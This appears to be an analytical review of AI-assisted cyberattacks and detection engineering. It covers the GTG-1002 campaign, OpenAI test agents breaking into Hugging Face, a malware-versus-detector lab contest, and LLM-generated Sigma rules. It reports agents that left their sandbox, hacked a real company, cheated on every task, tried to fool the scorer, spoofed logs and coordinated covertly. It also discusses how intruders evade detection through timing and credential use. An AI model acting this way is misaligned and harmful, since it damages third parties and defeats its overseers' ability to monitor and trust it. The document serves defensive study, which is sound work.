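The 832 accounts are ones that Anthropic caught and that had records detailed enough to analyze, so careful attackers are probably underrepresented. They can run a model on their own hardware, where no company monitors them, or divide an attack among several accounts, so that one skilled operation could appear in the data as several people making modest requests.

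Bans may also distort the data on which stages attackers use AI for. If Anthropic closes an account while its owner is still writing malware, the record ends before any lateral movement. The low figure of 6.5 percent could then partly reflect how quickly Anthropic bans accounts. Guru and colleagues don't report how long the accounts were active.

The data also record what attackers wanted, not what they achieved. Verizon could roughly compare the two for the first step of an attack. Phishing accounted for 44 percent of the AI-assisted techniques for getting into a network, but its share of actual breaches has barely changed in several years. AI may have improved the emails without making them more effective. Exploiting software flaws accounted for 32 percent of those techniques and has become the most common way in, at 31 percent of breaches. AI could be part of the reason, but the breach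 data aren't enough to tell.

The accounts used publicly available models, mostly through the coding tool Claude Code. Guru and colleagues describe a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, as approaching the most skilled human researchers at finding and exploiting flaws. Attackers with a model that strong might not need the well-known techniques that dominate the 2025 data.

Victims' records may not be enough to check any of this. Verizon doubts that an organization would notice an attacker's use of AI, and Sophos notes that it is often invisible to the victim. A stolen password works the same way whether a person or an agent types it, and malware may contain no sign of who or what wrote it. Unless an attacker leaves a server exposed or a prompt inside a program, the AI company may be the only party besides the attacker that knows AI was used.

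## Incident reports: intrusions run by AI agents

GTG-1002 is the clearest case of people directing an AI operator against real targets, though it used an unremarkable number of techniques. According to *Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large-scale AI-orchestrated cyberattack*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, the Chinese state-sponsored group targeted about 30 large tech companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work independently.

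*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how Anthropic, which supplies Claude, detected suspicious activity in mid-September 2025 and spent ten days mapping the operation. At the peak, Claude was making thousands of requests, often several per second. Anthropic then banned the accounts and notified the affected organizations, according to The National CIO Review's *Claude at the Center of the First Documented AI-Driven Cyberattack*. It also trained new classifiers to recognize similar misuse.

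The pyramid has no level for an attacker's account with an AI company. Banning the account, like canceling an access key, stops the operator's attacks on every target at once, but only until the group opens new accounts or switches models. Anthropic warned that attackers could misuse other capable models in the same way.

The group mostly ran ordinary open-source tools for security testing, such as network scanners and password crackers. Defenders have signatures for many of these, so a rule at the tool level might have fired. But hired testers run the same programs, and they caused many of the harmless alerts that Yang and colleagues studied. An analyst who saw a familiar scanner would have had to work out whether someone had authorized it. Because the tools were free, the group could also easily have replaced any that were blocked.

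Claude also made mistakes that a victim could have seen. Anthropic found that it sometimes claimed to have obtained credentials that didn't work. A burst of failed logins is a useful sign of an intrusion, though a better model would probably cause fewer.

*Mexican Government Multi-Agency AI-Assisted Breach*, a wiki entry, describes a single operator who used two AI platforms against nine Mexican government targets over about seven weeks. Gambit Security disclosed the campaign in February 2026 after recovering the attacker's files. Those files show what the attacker did, but they are poor evidence of what the agencies' detection rules caught or missed.

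### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets that anyone can download. In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI models broke into its servers while taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. OpenAI had disabled some safeguards to measure what the models could do, but it hadn't meant them to leave the test environment. This is the closest documented case to a rogue AI, although the agents were still working on their assigned task, using methods nobody had authorized.

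Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the detection to a system in which a language model separates security signals from everyday noise. Correlating several signals exposed the intrusion. This is close to the loose correlation that Feffer and colleagues recommend, and is the best evidence from a real AI-run attack that the approach can work. But the disclosure doesn't name the signals, so it doesn't show which rules caught the intrusion or where they sit on the pyramid.

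The agents first ran a command on Hugging Face's servers on Saturday 11 July. In under 13 hours, according to OpenAI's technical report, they went from one compromised worker, a program that processes datasets, to administrative access across several server clusters. Pixel Envy's *Hugging Face Publishes a Technical Writeup of the OpenAI Autonomous Exploit* quotes Hugging Face's estimate that the intrusion lasted roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, but only after most of the damage had been done.

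Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that a signal took longer to reach anyone that weekend. Even a good behavior rule helps little if nobody reads its alerts until after the weekend.

Hugging Face ended the intrusion by closing the weaknesses that the agents had used to get in, rebuilding the compromised machines, and revoking the stolen credentials. It didn't need to recognize any of the attacker's tools, and a blocklist of them would have been out of date almost immediately. The security company HiddenLayer found two public repositories where the agents had stored their working files. Its analysis, which also appears as SC Media's *Dead drops in public*, catalogs 544 objects, including dozens of separately named tool families. The agents ran four different programs for controlling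 compromised machines within 8 hours and 36 minutes.

That window covers only about 8 percent of the campaign, and HiddenLayer doesn't show that defenders forced the agents to switch. The agents may have written new programs because it was easy. Either way, a defender who blocked one of the four would still have faced the others.

### What OpenAI noticed

OpenAI had more warning than Hugging Face. Around 26 May, one of its teams saw an agent leaving messages for other agents on the package server, which stored software for the test machines. The team also saw instances of forbidden internet access, and three alerts followed.

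| Date | What set off the alert | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | Port sweeping, or checking many machines for open network services | Investigated, and let the test continue |
| 5 July | The package server had crashed under the agents' activity | Took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the paths they had used; resumed testing on 7 July |
| 19 July | Unusual calls to services that manage identities and permissions | Stopped the test, then cut off most outbound traffic and removed the package server from the environment |

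A monitoring tool raised the alerts of 27 June and 19 July by detecting behavior, as Bianco would have advised. The alert of 5 July depended on the agents overloading a server, which a more careful intruder would avoid. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several of the warning signs.

OpenAI responded to the 5 July alert by removing a password, some paths on one server and some kinds of request. By 8 July the agents were online again through a different flaw, with a new version of the message board. In the pyramid's terms, OpenAI detected behavior near the top but removed things near the bottom. Detecting a behavior doesn't help much if the response removes only one way of doing it, and this response set the agents back about a day of work after testing resumed.

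The later response removed things the agents needed to work. OpenAI stopped ExploitGym from running, initially blocked all outbound network access from the test machines, and by 25 July had stopped all training and inference for the research model that did most of the hacking. Only the company that runs a model, not the victim, can take that last step.

OpenAI found out late that its agents had broken into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing which model was behind it. The alert of 19 July concerned separate activity against OpenAI's own systems. While investigating it, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that Hugging Face had already done so, which is how OpenAI learned that it was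 responsible.

The matching credentials, a server name belonging to OpenAI, and an account on an outside storage service connected the two investigations. All three are exact values that an attacker can change, so they would have been a weak basis for a detection rule, but they were well suited to confirming that two companies were looking at one intrusion. *Further public evidence of the OpenAI HuggingFace attack* describes how outsiders similarly used public records, tracing the agents' accounts through file metadata and noticing that the agents had added "_c2", short for command and control, to many script names.

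### Other tests that reached real networks

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organizations during misconfigured security tests dating back to April. Anadolu Agency's report, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), adds that 15 systems ran a malicious package by one of the models, Mythos 5. The package had been on PyPI, a public library of Python software. At least three months passed between the earliest tests and the disclosure, compared with days at Hugging Face. A published package is one of the few cases where low-level indicators are nearly enough for the cleanup, because every affected organization can search for its fixed name and contents.

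Sometimes a person stops an attack before any detection rule is involved. In one case in the UK AI Security Institute's August 2026 report, the maintainer of an open-source project rejected malicious code. On 13 July, the agents changed one of Hugging Face's private code repositories and opened a draft request to merge the change, but nobody merged it. However, the request had already set off an automatic job that ran the agents' code, so human review can protect a release without protecting the machines that build it.

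### Who wrote the accounts

Most of what is known about these intrusions comes from the companies involved. OpenAI and Anthropic each described how their own controls failed, and Anthropic also judged how dangerous GTG-1002 was. Hugging Face described its own defense.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, did the main outside review of the Hugging Face attack. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe six days of work at OpenAI's offices. They state that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. But OpenAI asked for the review and set its scope, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The review stops at 13 July, so it doesn't cover the alert of 19 July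 or OpenAI's response. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants deeper access for such inquiries, which could take weeks or months.

The review corrected Hugging Face's account on one point, the agents' motive. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face as believing that the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that within four hours the agents had found a way to cheat on every task, and that they then spent days trying to trick the scoring program into accepting the cheats. Hugging Face could reconstruct what the agents did but could only infer why, whereas the reviewers could study the agents' reasoning.

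The review also showed that the agents tried to tamper with logs. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, 7 percent of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense assumes intact logs when it scores a rule, and that assumption is unsafe for any log that an AI agent can write to.

A few cases also can't show how often such attacks happen or how defenders usually fare. Careful operators are less likely to appear in any report, and the agents in the July tests, unlike spies, had no reason to stay hidden for months. They did take some precautions. Hugging Face had to separate genuine damage from decoy activity, and an employee who helped write its reconstruction described the agent as somewhat cautious (Fortune, 2026).

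### Traces that didn't depend on the tool

The agents changed tools freely, but they left other traces. Hugging Face and its investigators found most of these only afterwards.

| Trace | Noticed during the attack | Found afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Volume and tempo | Anthropic saw the rate of requests to Claude; OpenAI's package server crashed | Hugging Face counted 17,613 actions |
| Use of credentials | OpenAI's tool flagged unusual identity calls on 19 July | The chain from one worker's credential to Hugging Face's private network and source code |
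| Outbound connections | An OpenAI team saw forbidden internet access in May | Commands that passed through a public dataset on Hugging Face's own site |
| Calls to a model | Anthropic saw them as the supplier | Hugging Face learned from OpenAI which models had attacked it |
| Coordination | OpenAI's responders saw the message board in June | About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and about 700 had joined the attack |

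Hugging Face's unnamed signals may have included some of the traces in the right-hand column. But its count of the agents' actions came largely from the logs of an outside test machine that the agents had taken over and used as a base, so it couldn't have seen that many actions from its own network as they happened.

The security company Elastic matched the attack stage by stage to rules it already sells. It recommends watching for outcomes, such as a data-processing program that starts a command shell, a process that collects credentials, unusual use of those credentials, or a new program that contacts an unfamiliar destination. This supports Verizon's finding that AI mostly repeats known techniques. But Elastic replayed the attack with mock data based on public reports, and it doesn't claim that the rules would catch agents designed to evade them.

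Some of the listed rules also seem narrower than their purpose. Several mention particular programs in their names, such as curl, wget and grep, and Uetz and colleagues showed how fragile that kind of condition can be. Others are named after a request, such as creating an access token for a service account. An agent that needs that token has to make the request, whatever program it uses.

### Invariants or habits

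High volume and speed are mostly habits that an attacker could change. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* lists 1,135 actions by the agents on 10 July, less than one a minute, and 7,677 on 11 July, about five a minute. A person with a script could match that pace. An attacker who spread all 17,613 actions over three months would average about eight an hour.

But slowing down can force an intruder to steal more credentials, and each theft is another chance of detection. HiddenLayer found that one stolen credential for Hugging Face's cloud account was valid for just over six hours. In Canale's simulation, an intruder could stay below the alert threshold by leaving one signal every six hours. With credentials that expire as fast as this one, the same intruder would have to keep stealing new ones. Defenders can therefore use short-lived credentials to make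 slow intrusions easier to detect, even when the operator doesn't mind waiting.

The number of actions is harder to reduce than their speed, because an intruder who doesn't know a network has to explore it. Fortune reports that most of the actions failed. Failed requests help defenders because servers can log them, and legitimate software rarely makes dozens of unauthorized requests. A more capable agent would probably need fewer attempts, and one with inside knowledge might need very few. The need to explore still sets a minimum number of actions, but nobody has measured it.

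Credential use is the closest thing to a constant in the agents' behavior. At nearly every stage after the break-in, the agents at Hugging Face acted under an identity that the system accepted, and the service that checked the identity could log it. The agents that set off OpenAI's alert on 19 July had issued themselves new administrator credentials, so a rule for password theft would have missed them. They still had to use those credentials, and the monitoring tool flagged that use.

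The login is the only step an attacker can't avoid, though, and legitimate users log in too. A rule therefore has to look for suspicious activity, such as a credential's first use from a new place or a worker suddenly listing every secret in a cluster. An attacker can hide some of these signs by working from a machine inside the network. Rules that detect credential theft aren't enough either, because the agents began with 14 user credentials they found in a public dataset, which no rule on Hugging Face's servers could have detected.

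An operator outside the network also needs a connection to send commands and receive results, but can change its destination and timing. The agents' program on Hugging Face's workers checked for new commands every five seconds, an interval an attacker can change with one setting, and fetched them from Hugging Face's own site. A rule for unfamiliar domains would probably have ignored that traffic. A better rule would flag uploads to that site from types of workers that have no reason to make them. The system's owner can identify those workers, but the writer of a public rule can't.

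Calls to a model are a poor sign of this kind of attack. GTG-1002 and the July agents ran their models away from the victim's machines, so the compromised workers only had to run an ordinary script. Malware such as PROMPTSTEAL does call a model from the victim's computer, but a defender sees the call only if the model is an outside service. Elastic recommends using its rule for connections to common AI services as background for an investigation, not as a detector. An attacker could also avoid these services by running an open model, as Hugging Face did in its own response. When hosted AI models refused to process the attack data, it ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers to analyze the whole action log.

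Most traces of the agents' coordination were also on the attacker's side. InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) reports that the agents did things together that they couldn't have done alone, so a capable attacker has good reason to use many agents. The July agents used OpenAI's package server as a message board because they were supposed to be isolated from one another, but someone who meant to run a team of agents would give them a private channel. The victim might then see only side effects, such as two agents repeating a step that had already worked.

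Elastic lists that repetition among the signs of an AI operator, along with sound technical moves followed by malformed commands, invented input, and the name of the test in search terms. It advises using these signs only as context for other alerts. Like the misspelled User-Agent strings in Bianco's original post, they are easy to fix once the attacker knows about them. But an attacker may not have to fix them one at a time, since a new model could remove several at once.

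The company that runs the model also has the agents' reasoning as evidence. A comment on the forum copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* quotes an agent that guessed another agent had uploaded malicious datasets, called this malicious and refused to take part. Someone watching for such statements could have learned of the attack while it was happening. OpenAI now plans to monitor its models' reasoning more closely. But if an attacker hosts the model, only the attacker can read its reasoning, and the victim has only the logins, the refused requests and whatever connection carries the commands.

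## Laboratory contests in which both sides adapt

An incident report describes one attack on one set of defenses, but in a laboratory an experimenter can repeat the attack, keep the versions that got through, and change the defense between runs. Most earlier work on self-modifying malware trained a program against a fixed detector. Luo (2026), in *Whetstones*, built an attacker, a detector and a network to run them on, then ran four rounds between them.

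### The laboratory

Luo's network had eight identical virtual Linux machines and no outside connection. The attacker was a program of about 600 kilobytes that used a small trained model to decide when to act. It could read files, report to its controller, install itself so that it restarted, and copy itself to other machines. It was limited to 12 built-in kinds of action, so unlike an AI operator based on a language model, it couldn't write new tools.

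In July 2026 this program completed a chain of tasks on one machine running four security products, including Microsoft Defender, and none of them raised an alert. However, Luo had turned off Defender's cloud analysis and had given Falco, which matches rules against what programs do, only 25 rules.

Luo produced variants of the program for the contest by changing its settings file, which controls things like the timing of its actions and where it stores itself. The defense ranged from no monitoring to active hunting. At the highest level, a patrol searched for the attacker every 90 seconds and killed any copy it confirmed, while a separate sweep searched the disk for the attacker's files.

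A variant survived if it was still running when the round ended. Luo also recorded how many tasks each variant completed, because an idle program is hard to find but useless to an attacker. Both results came from the machines' records, not from a score the experimenter assigned.

### Four rounds

| Round | Defense | Attackers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ready-made rules with an automatic response | 6 variants at 2 grades of defense (12 conditions) | No alerts, and every variant survived |
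| 2 | Patrols, with a sweep after 5 minutes | 9 variants, 3 runs each | None survived |
| 3 | Patrols, with the sweep put off to 15 minutes | 8 variants, 3 runs each | The longest-lived lasted just under 8 minutes |
| 4 | Patrols, with a sweep after 8 minutes of a 10-minute run | 8 variants, 3 runs each | One survived all 3 runs, one survived 2, and six survived none |

Luo concludes from the first round that blacklisting puts no pressure on attackers to change, since fast and slow variants did equally well. This fits Bianco's point that an indicator causes no pain unless someone acts on it. But no rule fired, because nobody had written one for this new program. Some were Falco rules, which match activity as well as names or hashes. So the round shows that ready-made rules missed a new tool, but it doesn't compare the bottom of the pyramid with the top.

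The second round comes closer to testing the tool level. The sweep searched for traits that Luo knew this family of programs had, such as the folder that held the program's model. One variant got past two patrols by changing its rhythm before the sweep killed it. Luo warns that the result is evidence about a defense that already knows the attacker's family, not about one that detects an unknown attacker by its behavior.

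Luo then eased the defense, because a round without survivors does not show which variants are better. The variant that survived the fourth round therefore faced a sweep later in the round than the variants that were eliminated in the second.

### What the survivor got past

The surviving variant completed its tasks, and six patrols in a row failed to detect it. Luo made this possible by turning the code's limit on how irregular the program's timing could be into a setting, and by letting the variants use different storage locations. Luo chose which settings could vary, and the winning variant combined nearly all of them, so *Whetstones* overstates the outcome when it presents it as blind selection finding the two weaknesses that theory had predicted.

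The winner was "undetected" only in the sense that it kept running. The sweep found and deleted every variant's model files, including the winner's, but the winner had already loaded them into memory. Luo plans to add a search, one minute after each sweep, for programs whose files have disappeared. The fourth round had only one sweep, so it doesn't show whether the winner would have survived that search or a second sweep. Three runs are also very few, since a variant that survives only 37 percent of the time would survive all three about once in 20 attempts.

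Hiding slowed the attacker to about a quarter of its original speed. The unmodified program completed 13 tasks in about three minutes before a patrol killed it, whereas the version that survived completed 10 in ten minutes. This slowdown is a rough measure of pain, which the tests of fixed rules didn't provide, but it might hardly matter to an attacker who isn't in a hurry.

In this contest, an expert mistook a surface feature, steady rhythm, for an invariant. Luo at first considered it an inherent property of any program pursuing a goal, because long pauses would make the program too slow to respond. A later experiment refuted this when the program, with the same average pace but more irregular timing, got past the rhythm test without doing any less work.

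The patrols had another weakness. Ordinary system processes can also keep a steady rhythm, so the patrols killed a process only if its program was stored somewhere suspicious. Like an exclusion, this check lowers the whole rule under MITRE's scoring to the level of the storage location, which an attacker can change.

An earlier series of tests between the same attacker and detector produced a more reliable signal. The detector recognized the attacker when it tried to persist through scheduled tasks, because that requires writing to particular places in the system. Luo attributes this to the attacker's objective rather than to poor disguise. The patrols in the fourth round looked for timing patterns, so the survivor evaded only that test and one sweep, which is much less than evading behavior rules in general.

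### The 93 percent

Luo reports that the detector flagged 93 percent of the original attacker's recorded events, with 3.84 percent false positives after Luo set the detector's thresholds on a machine it hadn't seen before. The detector has several parts, including a small language model trained on records of normal activity, a library of known attack sequences and the rhythm test.

The two figures come from different configurations. When Luo switched the parts on and off, the complete detector flagged 93 percent of the attacker's events and 24.7 percent of harmless ones. The rhythm test alone flagged 89.7 percent of the attacker's events and 9.3 percent of harmless ones, while the language model alone flagged 0.4 percent of the attacker's. Without the rhythm test, the other parts together flagged 73.9 percent of the attacker's events and 21.5 percent of harmless ones. The rhythm test was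 therefore the best part at telling the two apart, but the fourth-round survivor later got past it. On a hypothetical computer that logs 10,000 harmless events a day, a false positive rate of 24.7 percent would produce 2,470 false matches a day, and a rate of 3.84 percent would produce 384.

Luo also tested the method on attacks created by others, using OpTC, a public set of logs from 500 Windows computers released by the US defense research agency DARPA. The logs include three red-team campaigns. On six targeted computers, the detector flagged 23 to 87 percent of the attack events, with an average of 63 percent. It did worst on the campaign in which the red team behaved most like ordinary users.

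It flagged 5 to 24 percent of harmless events on computers that the red team hadn't targeted. Luo attributes this to normal activity drifting away from the training data. But the rate was highest on 23 September, the test day closest to the 16 September training data, so drift over time can't be the whole explanation.

Luo alone built the attacker, the detector and the sweeps that used knowledge of the attacker's traits, so the contest needs independent replication. Luo has published the detector and a harmless version of the generator that makes the variants, but withholds the working attacker as too dangerous to release. Anyone repeating the contest would have to supply their own attacker, which would make the test better. Luo has registered such an experiment, which uses MITRE's attack-simulation tool Caldera, but hasn't reported a result.

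### Counting actions instead of timing them

Luo's answer to irregular timing is to count unusual events. In the timing experiment, about 9 percent of the attacker's events looked unusual to the detector, compared with 2.7 percent of harmless events. A single unusual event means little, but an excess of them becomes obvious as they add up. Luo estimates the number of attacker events needed as:

N = (z₁ + z₂)² × q(1 − q) / d²

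Here q is the share of harmless events that look unusual (0.027), and d is how much higher that share is among the attacker's events (0.063). The value z₁ = 4.75 keeps the chance of a false alarm at one in a million, and z₂ = 1.28 gives a 90 percent chance of detection. The result is about 240 events.

This figure is probably too low, because the formula assumes that the attacker's events vary as little as harmless ones. Allowing for their greater variation raises it to about 325 events. In the experiment, 150 actions produced about 350 events, so 325 events would correspond to roughly 140 actions.

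Time doesn't appear in the formula, so an attacker who works more slowly delays both detection and the job by the same factor. Defenders therefore have a reason to care about how much exploring an intruder has to do, whatever tools the intruder uses. The agents that broke into Hugging Face took thousands of actions, though in a very different system.

The method can miss an attacker whose task is small enough to finish before reaching the threshold. An attacker who mostly runs commands that are common on that machine makes d smaller, and halving d quadruples N. The defender also has to keep counting over the whole intrusion, since a counter that restarts every few minutes may never collect enough events. Luo had tested the count only on stored data and hadn't yet put it into the running detector.

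### Writing rules by machine

AI can write attack tools, and several systems from 2026 use it to write detection rules. *From Threat Intelligence to Detection* (Ghaffarzadegan, Nour and colleagues, 2026) describes AutoSigma, which turns written reports about attackers into Sigma rules. The same team's ARMS starts from an existing rule and writes new ones for other techniques that an attacker might use instead (*Automated Rule Mutation for Emerging Attack Variants using Infrastructure-Aware Technique Proximity*, 2026).

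*RulePilot* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that writes Splunk queries from plain descriptions and can convert them for Microsoft's SIEM. *Sigma-Hunter* (Davaslioglu and Kompella, 2026) trains small models on 3,635 public Sigma rules so that analysts can draft rules on networks with no outside connection.

| System | Test set | Baseline | Measured gain | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
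| AutoSigma | Reports on the groups APT28, APT29 and APT41, and 20 blog posts on cloud security | An earlier system and plain language models | Better rule validity, relevance, ATT&CK coverage and robustness to poor reports | Not among these measures |
| ARMS | 50 public Sigma rules | GPT-4o without the added steps | 89–96% of new rules judged valid, against 55% | Not counted |
| RulePilot | Descriptions of existing rules, and runs in Splunk | The same kind of models without the added steps | Text up to 107.4% more similar to the human-written rules | Only on the test logs |
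| Sigma-Hunter | 188 rules held back from training | General-purpose models | Overall score of 8.17, against 7.88 for the best of them | A model judged how selective each rule looked |

Similarity to a human-written rule is a weak measure, because two rules can share most of their text and match different events. Wang and colleagues therefore also ran their rules in Splunk, and they report F1 scores of up to 1.00. F1 combines the share of matches that are correct with the share of malicious records found, so it penalizes false matches, but only those in the test logs. They found that the models had trouble with log fields and conditions, and they still want a person to check each rule.

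In Sigma-Hunter's test, each prompt included the original rule's condition, its field names and some of the values it looked for, so the model was completing a partial rule. Davaslioglu and Kompella also found that several models wrote correctly formatted rules with weak detection logic, so a format check gives little assurance that a rule is good.

### From a report to a rule

AutoSigma first extracts the attacker's names, tools and techniques from a report. It fills gaps from public databases of software flaws and from ATT&CK, and splits the attack into single steps. For each step, it uses the most similar rules in the public Sigma collection as templates. One language model then writes a rule and another criticizes it, for up to five rounds.

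The critic can object that a condition is too broad, but it only reads the rule and doesn't run it on an organization's logs. The test may also be easier than it looks, because AutoSigma always downloads the latest Sigma collection, which may already contain rules that people wrote from the same well-known reports. A report on a new group would have fewer similar rules to use as templates. AutoSigma's rules are also meant to cover the report's indicators, and a rule that requires a particular hash or address would score at level 1 on MITRE's scale.

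### From one technique to its neighbors

An attacker can evade even a perfect behavior rule by switching to another technique. ARMS therefore looks for alternatives among related entries under the same ATT&CK heading, techniques with similarly worded descriptions, and techniques that need the same conditions and serve the same tactic. It then drops those that don't apply to the organization's computers, such as macOS techniques on a Windows-only network. For each remaining technique, it takes the closest script from Atomic Red Team and has a language model write a rule to match.

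The 50 starting rules produced 168 to 179 new ones, depending on the model. A security practitioner and a language model judged whether each was a valid variant. Plain GPT-4o produced 93, about a third of which were unchanged copies of the originals. GPT-4o was an old model by 2026, so a newer one might have narrowed the gap. The step that removes inapplicable alternatives raised the share of new rules relevant to the example organization from 70 to 97 percent.

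Ghaffarzadegan and colleagues also used Caldera to attack a Windows machine from a Linux one. ARMS had produced 49 to 55 rules that applied to this setup, and at least 94 percent of them detected the attacks. GPT-4o alone had produced 15 applicable rules, and 87 percent of those detected the attacks.

This doesn't show that ARMS covers an attacker's alternatives well. Each new rule follows one script, so it may recognize only one way of carrying out the new technique, and the tests of fixed rules showed that a reworded command can easily defeat such a rule. Some of the alternatives also aren't real substitutes. In the researchers' example, ARMS starts from the technique for listing user accounts and suggests the one for listing running processes. Both serve the tactic of discovery, but an intruder who needs account names can't get them from a list of processes.

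The researchers exclude attacks that have no established traces and custom tools that differ from what the catalogs document. An AI operator is likely to produce such tools. The researchers also recommend that people review uncertain rules before deployment.

### Whether cheap rules offset cheap tools

A defender has to write a rule and then check what it matches on the organization's own systems. AI shortens the writing much more than the checking. In *From Attack Simulation to SIEM Rule*, Maiorano (2026) estimates, without having timed anyone, that an analyst takes 30 to 60 minutes to write a rule by hand and a few minutes to review one that a program has filled in from a template.

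The same work shows why the checking matters. Maiorano's rules detect attacks on chatbots and web applications. The chatbot rules matched 30 of 50 harmful prompts from a public collection when run outside a SIEM search engine, but only 15 when run in a real one, where they also matched 7.7 percent of harmless messages. In Luo's laboratory, training a new detection model took about three minutes. But when Luo moved a model and its thresholds from one machine to others, the model flagged 92 percent of harmless events. Reducing this to a usable level required 20 minutes of normal activity from each new machine.

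Attackers also have to test their tools, but when the rules are public they can do this privately and automatically. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a defender needs 30 minutes to write a rule and 60 to check it, while an attacker needs 180 minutes to rewrite a tool and 30 to test it. The attacker spends 210 minutes and the defender 90. Now suppose AI cuts writing the rule and rewriting the tool to 5 minutes each, and the attacker's testing to 5, but the defender's checking still takes 60. The attacker then spends 10 minutes and the defender 65.

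On these numbers, a defender who writes a new rule for every new tool falls behind the attacker, even if a machine writes the rules. But a rule that still works after the attacker has rewritten a tool seven times takes the defender less time than the rewrites take the attacker. Which side has the advantage depends on how many rewrites a rule survives, which the pyramid is supposed to predict. Fast rule writing helps most when it produces a few rules for behavior that the attacker can't easily avoid, and least when it produces many narrow rules.

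Having many rules also creates work. ARMS would produce more than 10,000 new rules if it wrote as many for each of the roughly 3,000 public Sigma rules as it did in the test. An organization can quickly run them over a month of old logs, but somebody has to decide which matches are harmless, and each resulting exclusion may create a gap in detection.

Luo argues the opposite, that defenders have the advantage. Defenders can train on stored records as often as they like, while attackers have to learn by probing live systems and risk exposure with every attempt. Luo estimates that defenders learn 10,000 to 100,000 times faster, and recommends frequent small updates so that what attackers have learned goes out of date.

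But Luo's own attacker learned in a private cluster, against real Falco rules, without exposing itself to any victim. The argument holds only for defenses that an attacker can't copy. If a rule is public, the attacker regains the advantage, because an attacker who gets past it once in private can use the same method against everyone who relies on that rule.

Machine-written rules could be harder to copy if each organization generated its own and kept them private. ARMS comes close to this because its output depends on a description of the organization's systems, but it works from public rules, catalogs and scripts, so an attacker could run a similar program and prepare for the likely results. Rules based on an organization's own habits, such as which programs need to upload data, would be much harder to guess.

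### Opponents that fight back

ARMS's test network had no active defender. Caldera ran the attacks, and the researchers later searched the saved logs with the new rules. The test shows that the rules match those attacks, but not whether an alert would have come in time or what the attacker would have done after losing access. Luo's laboratory had a defender that killed programs within minutes, but the attacker had a fixed set of actions.

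Balassone and colleagues ran a contest in which AI agents faced live AI opponents. But wins and losses can't show which detections mattered, and an attacker that starts afresh each time can't learn from a defeat.

An experiment that combined these designs could directly test the pyramid's central claim. An AI operator would attack each network repeatedly, keeping its notes between rounds, while an automatic defender blocked whatever its rules detected. Some networks would use rules that score low on MITRE's scale and others would use rules that score high, with ordinary activity running on them so that researchers could count false alarms. The researchers would record how many rounds and hours the operator needed to get past each set of rules.
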